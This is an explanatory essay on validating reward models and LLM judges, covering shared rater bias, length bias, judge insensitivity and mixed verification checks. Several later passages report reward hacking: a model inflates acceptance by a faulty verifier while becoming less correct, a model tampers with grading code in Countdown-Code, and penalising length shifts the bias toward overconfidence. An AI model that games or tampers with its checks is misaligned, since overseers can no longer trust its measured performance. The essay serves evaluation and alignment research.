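GPT-4's correlation of .68 with the experts looks like good validation only on its own, because its scores agreed almost as well with the experts' ratings of other qualities. Most of the agreement therefore concerns something general about the summaries. For example, GPT-4's coherence score correlated .65 with the experts' ratings of coherence, but .75 with their ratings of fluency and of relevance. Its scores for different qualities also correlated more strongly with one another, on average, than with the experts' ratings of the same qualities, much like the teachers' ratings in Campbell and Fiske's invented matrix.

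Some of this general factor may be real, since a system that writes coherent summaries probably writes relevant ones too. The experts also had trouble telling those two qualities apart, with an estimated correlation of .86 between the underlying ratings. With only 17 systems, a difference of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. Even so, Xiao and colleagues found one automatic measure that responded only to consistency. It has a language model answer fill-in-the-blank questions about the article using the summary. They preferred it to GPT-4's grade as a measure of consistency, although it agreed slightly less with the experts.

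Newer work often applies the matrix to language models as test-takers instead of scorers. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes varying how a question is asked, for instance by using English and Bengali, to check whether an apparent ability depends on the language. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates a new personality questionnaire for language models with an established human one. Because both measures are questionnaires, agreement between them is closer to reliability than agreement with the models' behavior, which the paper also tests.

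*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), which is closer to the case of reward models, compares six automatic measures of reasoning across seven models and four datasets. Four of the measures tend to rise together when a model gives correct answers in a form that the scoring software can easily extract. Only one has no significant correlation with any of the others. Six scores may therefore contain far fewer than six separate pieces of information, although 28 overlapping observations are not enough to tell how many.

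### Stable judges that miss changes

Another approach tests a judge's reliability before comparing it with people. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures whether a judge's scores stay consistent when the wording of its instructions changes, and how much of the variation in its estimates exceeds measurement error. This is a sensible first step, but a judge that consistently scored answers by their length would pass, because the calculation doesn't separate quality from other stable properties of the answers.

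In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and asked seven language-model judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed the claim itself, so the verdict should have changed. Human annotators decided which edits changed the claim. A judge that never changed its verdict would get a perfect score on the style edits and zero on the others. At comparable settings, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that changed the claim.

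All seven judges, which came from several companies, also detected edits that widened a claim, say from "some patients" to "all patients," more often than edits that made it more certain, as from "may help" to "helps." The difference averaged 12 percentage points. A panel of these judges could therefore accept an overconfident claim almost unanimously. The test covers only one kind of judgment, though, and judges may respond better to changes in other qualities.

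### What each kind of difference can remove

Engineers can make the members of an ensemble differ in five main ways. The table ranks these by how much shared error each could remove:

| What differs | Errors it can remove | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Accidents of one training run | Everything that comes from the base model, the comparisons or the form of scoring |
| Pretraining seed | Peculiarities of one base model | Errors from the shared text collection, network design and comparisons |
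| Model family | Errors from one developer's text and design | Errors common to most language models, and errors in the comparisons |
| Preference data | Tastes and mistakes of one group of raters | Tastes that most raters share, and shortcuts that the task makes easy |
| Kind of check | Errors that trained scorers have in common | Faults of the new check, and any it shares with the old one |

The order is partly a judgment, because experiments usually vary only one or two of these at a time. It also depends on where an error comes from. Christian and colleagues traced a leaning toward certain values to the base model, so switching to another model family could help more there than collecting new comparisons. For a bias toward lists and long summaries, new comparisons would probably help more.

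Reward models can disagree often and still share an error that averaging does not remove. Eisenstein and colleagues report that two reward models built on separately pretrained bases chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time. Training on the average of the models' scores still doubled the length of the summaries. The models disagreed about many individual summaries but shared a preference for longer ones.

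The checks in the last row of the table differ from a reward model to varying degrees. A prompted judge is a language model that follows written instructions instead of learning from the comparisons. It can avoid errors peculiar to those comparisons, but it may have learned similar preferences from other human feedback. A program that compares a final answer with the known one does not reward style. It makes different errors, such as rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format, and it works only where the right answer is known.

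Human judgments are not always an independent check on a reward model. If the model learned from quick choices by paid raters, asking similar raters to make more quick choices repeats the original measurement. Experts who look up each claim use a different method, mostly because they look the claims up and less because of their expertise.

### Why a bias in the preferences survives

The training formula explains why most of these changes cannot remove a bias that the raters share. Suppose the raters respond to quality $q$ but also add 0.01 points for every word $L$:

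$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \sigma\big(q_2 - q_1 + 0.01(L_2 - L_1)\big)$$

If two answers are equally good and one is 100 words longer, the raters choose the longer one 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts a reward model until its score differences reproduce percentages like this. The scores that fit best are

$$r = q + 0.01L$$

plus a constant for each prompt. A new seed, a new base or a larger network may change how closely a reward model approaches these scores, but it doesn't change what training aims at. The term $0.01L$ is then an error that every accurate member of the ensemble has. More comparisons from the same raters would bring the members closer to the same wrong scores, so their agreement would rise.

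The usual accuracy test would also favor a biased reward model. On these pairs, a reward model that ignored length would match the raters' choices half the time, while one that always chose the longer answer would match them 73 percent of the time.

Surface features of answers can also partly predict which answers are preferred in published tests. Chen and colleagues trained a simple predictor only on features such as length and layout. It reproduced 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbots, where guessing would reproduce about half. *UNMASK* (2026) also reports surface cues in parts of RewardBench 2. In the subset that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest cues were features such as length and formatting, not particular words. In another subset, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 possible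 cues was significant. High accuracy on some test sets is therefore weaker evidence of validity than it appears.

New data removes the bias only if it comes from different raters or a different procedure. Engineers could have raters compare answers of equal length, or give them time to check facts. But crude corrections can go too far. In RewardBench, the better answer in each pair is never longer than the worse one. Chen and colleagues report that the shorter answer was correct in 59.7 percent of pairs, so a reward model could score better than chance by favoring short answers instead of long ones.

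### Training with more than one kind of check

A different kind of check that does not respond to length can remove the bias without new preference data. Several recent experiments train language models with a mixture of checks. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combined a mathematics reward model with a program that compares final answers with known ones.

The two checks make different mistakes. Tao and colleagues tested them on 750 answers to problems that are hard to grade automatically. The best program they tested accepted 68 percent of the correct answers and none of the incorrect ones. With a low threshold, the reward model accepted 92 percent of the correct answers but also 46 percent of the incorrect ones.

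Simply blending the two scores made training unstable, so the researchers used each check for a different purpose. The program determines which of two ranges an answer's score falls in, and the reward model determines where in that range it falls. In one version, answers the program rejects score between −0.05 and 0.05, and answers it accepts score between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can never raise a rejected answer's score above an accepted one's, but it still separates answers when the program accepts or rejects all of them.

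These are average scores, in percent, for a 4-billion-parameter model after training on 2,000 problems:

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model alone | Program alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

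The combination did best in every row. Part of its advantage came from an extra step that gave more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores varied widely. Without this step, the score in the first row fell from 62.0 to 60.8, still higher than with either check alone. Replacing the reward model with one ten times as large raised the first-row score only to 62.8. In this experiment, adding a second kind of check helped more than enlarging the reward model.

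The experiment is weaker evidence about protection from exploitation. All the runs began from the same model and used the same problems, but the main results do not compare them at the same KL distance from that model. The combination may have corrected errors, or the model trained on it may have learned faster because it received useful feedback on more problems. The main results also do not include an ensemble of reward models. Researchers could test the ranking directly by training one language model against several reward models and another against mixed checks, stopping both at the same KL distance, and comparing their answers on a measure that neither had trained on.

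Some systems use two kinds of accuracy check but apply only one to each answer. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes a method that scores accuracy with a program when a question has a definite answer and with a reward model when it does not. This lets engineers score a wider range of questions, but they cannot find mistakes by comparing the two checks on the same answer.

Checking answers with a program gives no protection if the language model can fool the program. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a small experiment in which an automatic checker already accepted many wrong answers before reinforcement learning began. Over training runs of only 320 responses each, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The same thing happened in all five runs, and again with a different starting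 model.

A second check can sometimes catch this. In the test environment *Countdown-Code*, a language model can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the code that grades its answer. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes training a model in this environment with both the grading code and a second network, which learns to distinguish the model's output from human demonstrations. The resulting model tampered very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained tampering. Training on the demonstrations without the grading code also led to little tampering but hardly improved accuracy.

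The researchers suspect that once tampering becomes common, the second network identifies it as typical of the language model and lowers its reward. If so, the protection comes partly from a check that keeps learning during training. They caution that the method won't always prevent exploitation and that it needs demonstrations that mostly show the desired behavior.

### Measures under search

The comparison between reward models and psychological tests no longer holds once training begins. In reinforcement learning, a language model answers thousands of times and is adjusted according to its scores, which can lead it to exploit flaws in the reward models. The people in Campbell and Fiske's studies did not get this repeated feedback. Teachers who learned the patterns in a particular test are a closer comparison, though they had far fewer attempts.

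We can use the invented matrix to estimate what a search would find. Suppose a language model writes 100 answers and we keep the one that one reward model scores highest for helpfulness. If everything is normally distributed, the winning score is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The answer's true helpfulness is 0.75 standard deviations above average, its accuracy 0.23, and its length 2.26. The search therefore makes the answer much longer but only slightly better. If very long answers are actually worse, we couldn't tell from the original matrix, because few of the answers behind it were that long.

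Correcting a known bias may also push training toward another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The answers became shorter, as intended, but the language model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

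The reward model's bias against uncertainty is a likely explanation. While longer answers could still raise the score, training put little pressure on the language model to sound more certain. Once length was penalized, sounding confident became an easier way to raise the score. A matrix that included only helpfulness, accuracy and length would not have shown this change, so the correction would have looked successful.

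Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This holds even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known, because the outcome depends on answers the language model will write only after training. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on correcting such biases reported the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

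They advise testing a correction on the answers that optimization produces, starting from at least two language models, and recording changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. For the matrix, this means recomputing the correlations on answers from the trained model. Those correlations should compare answers to the same prompt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an audit of 5,000 prompts in which a judge's overall correlation with the reference labels greatly overstated its usefulness for choosing among four answers, because much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. The same paper recommends that the two outside measures needed to estimate shared error work in different ways. For example, one could be an exact program and the other a judge that was not used in training.
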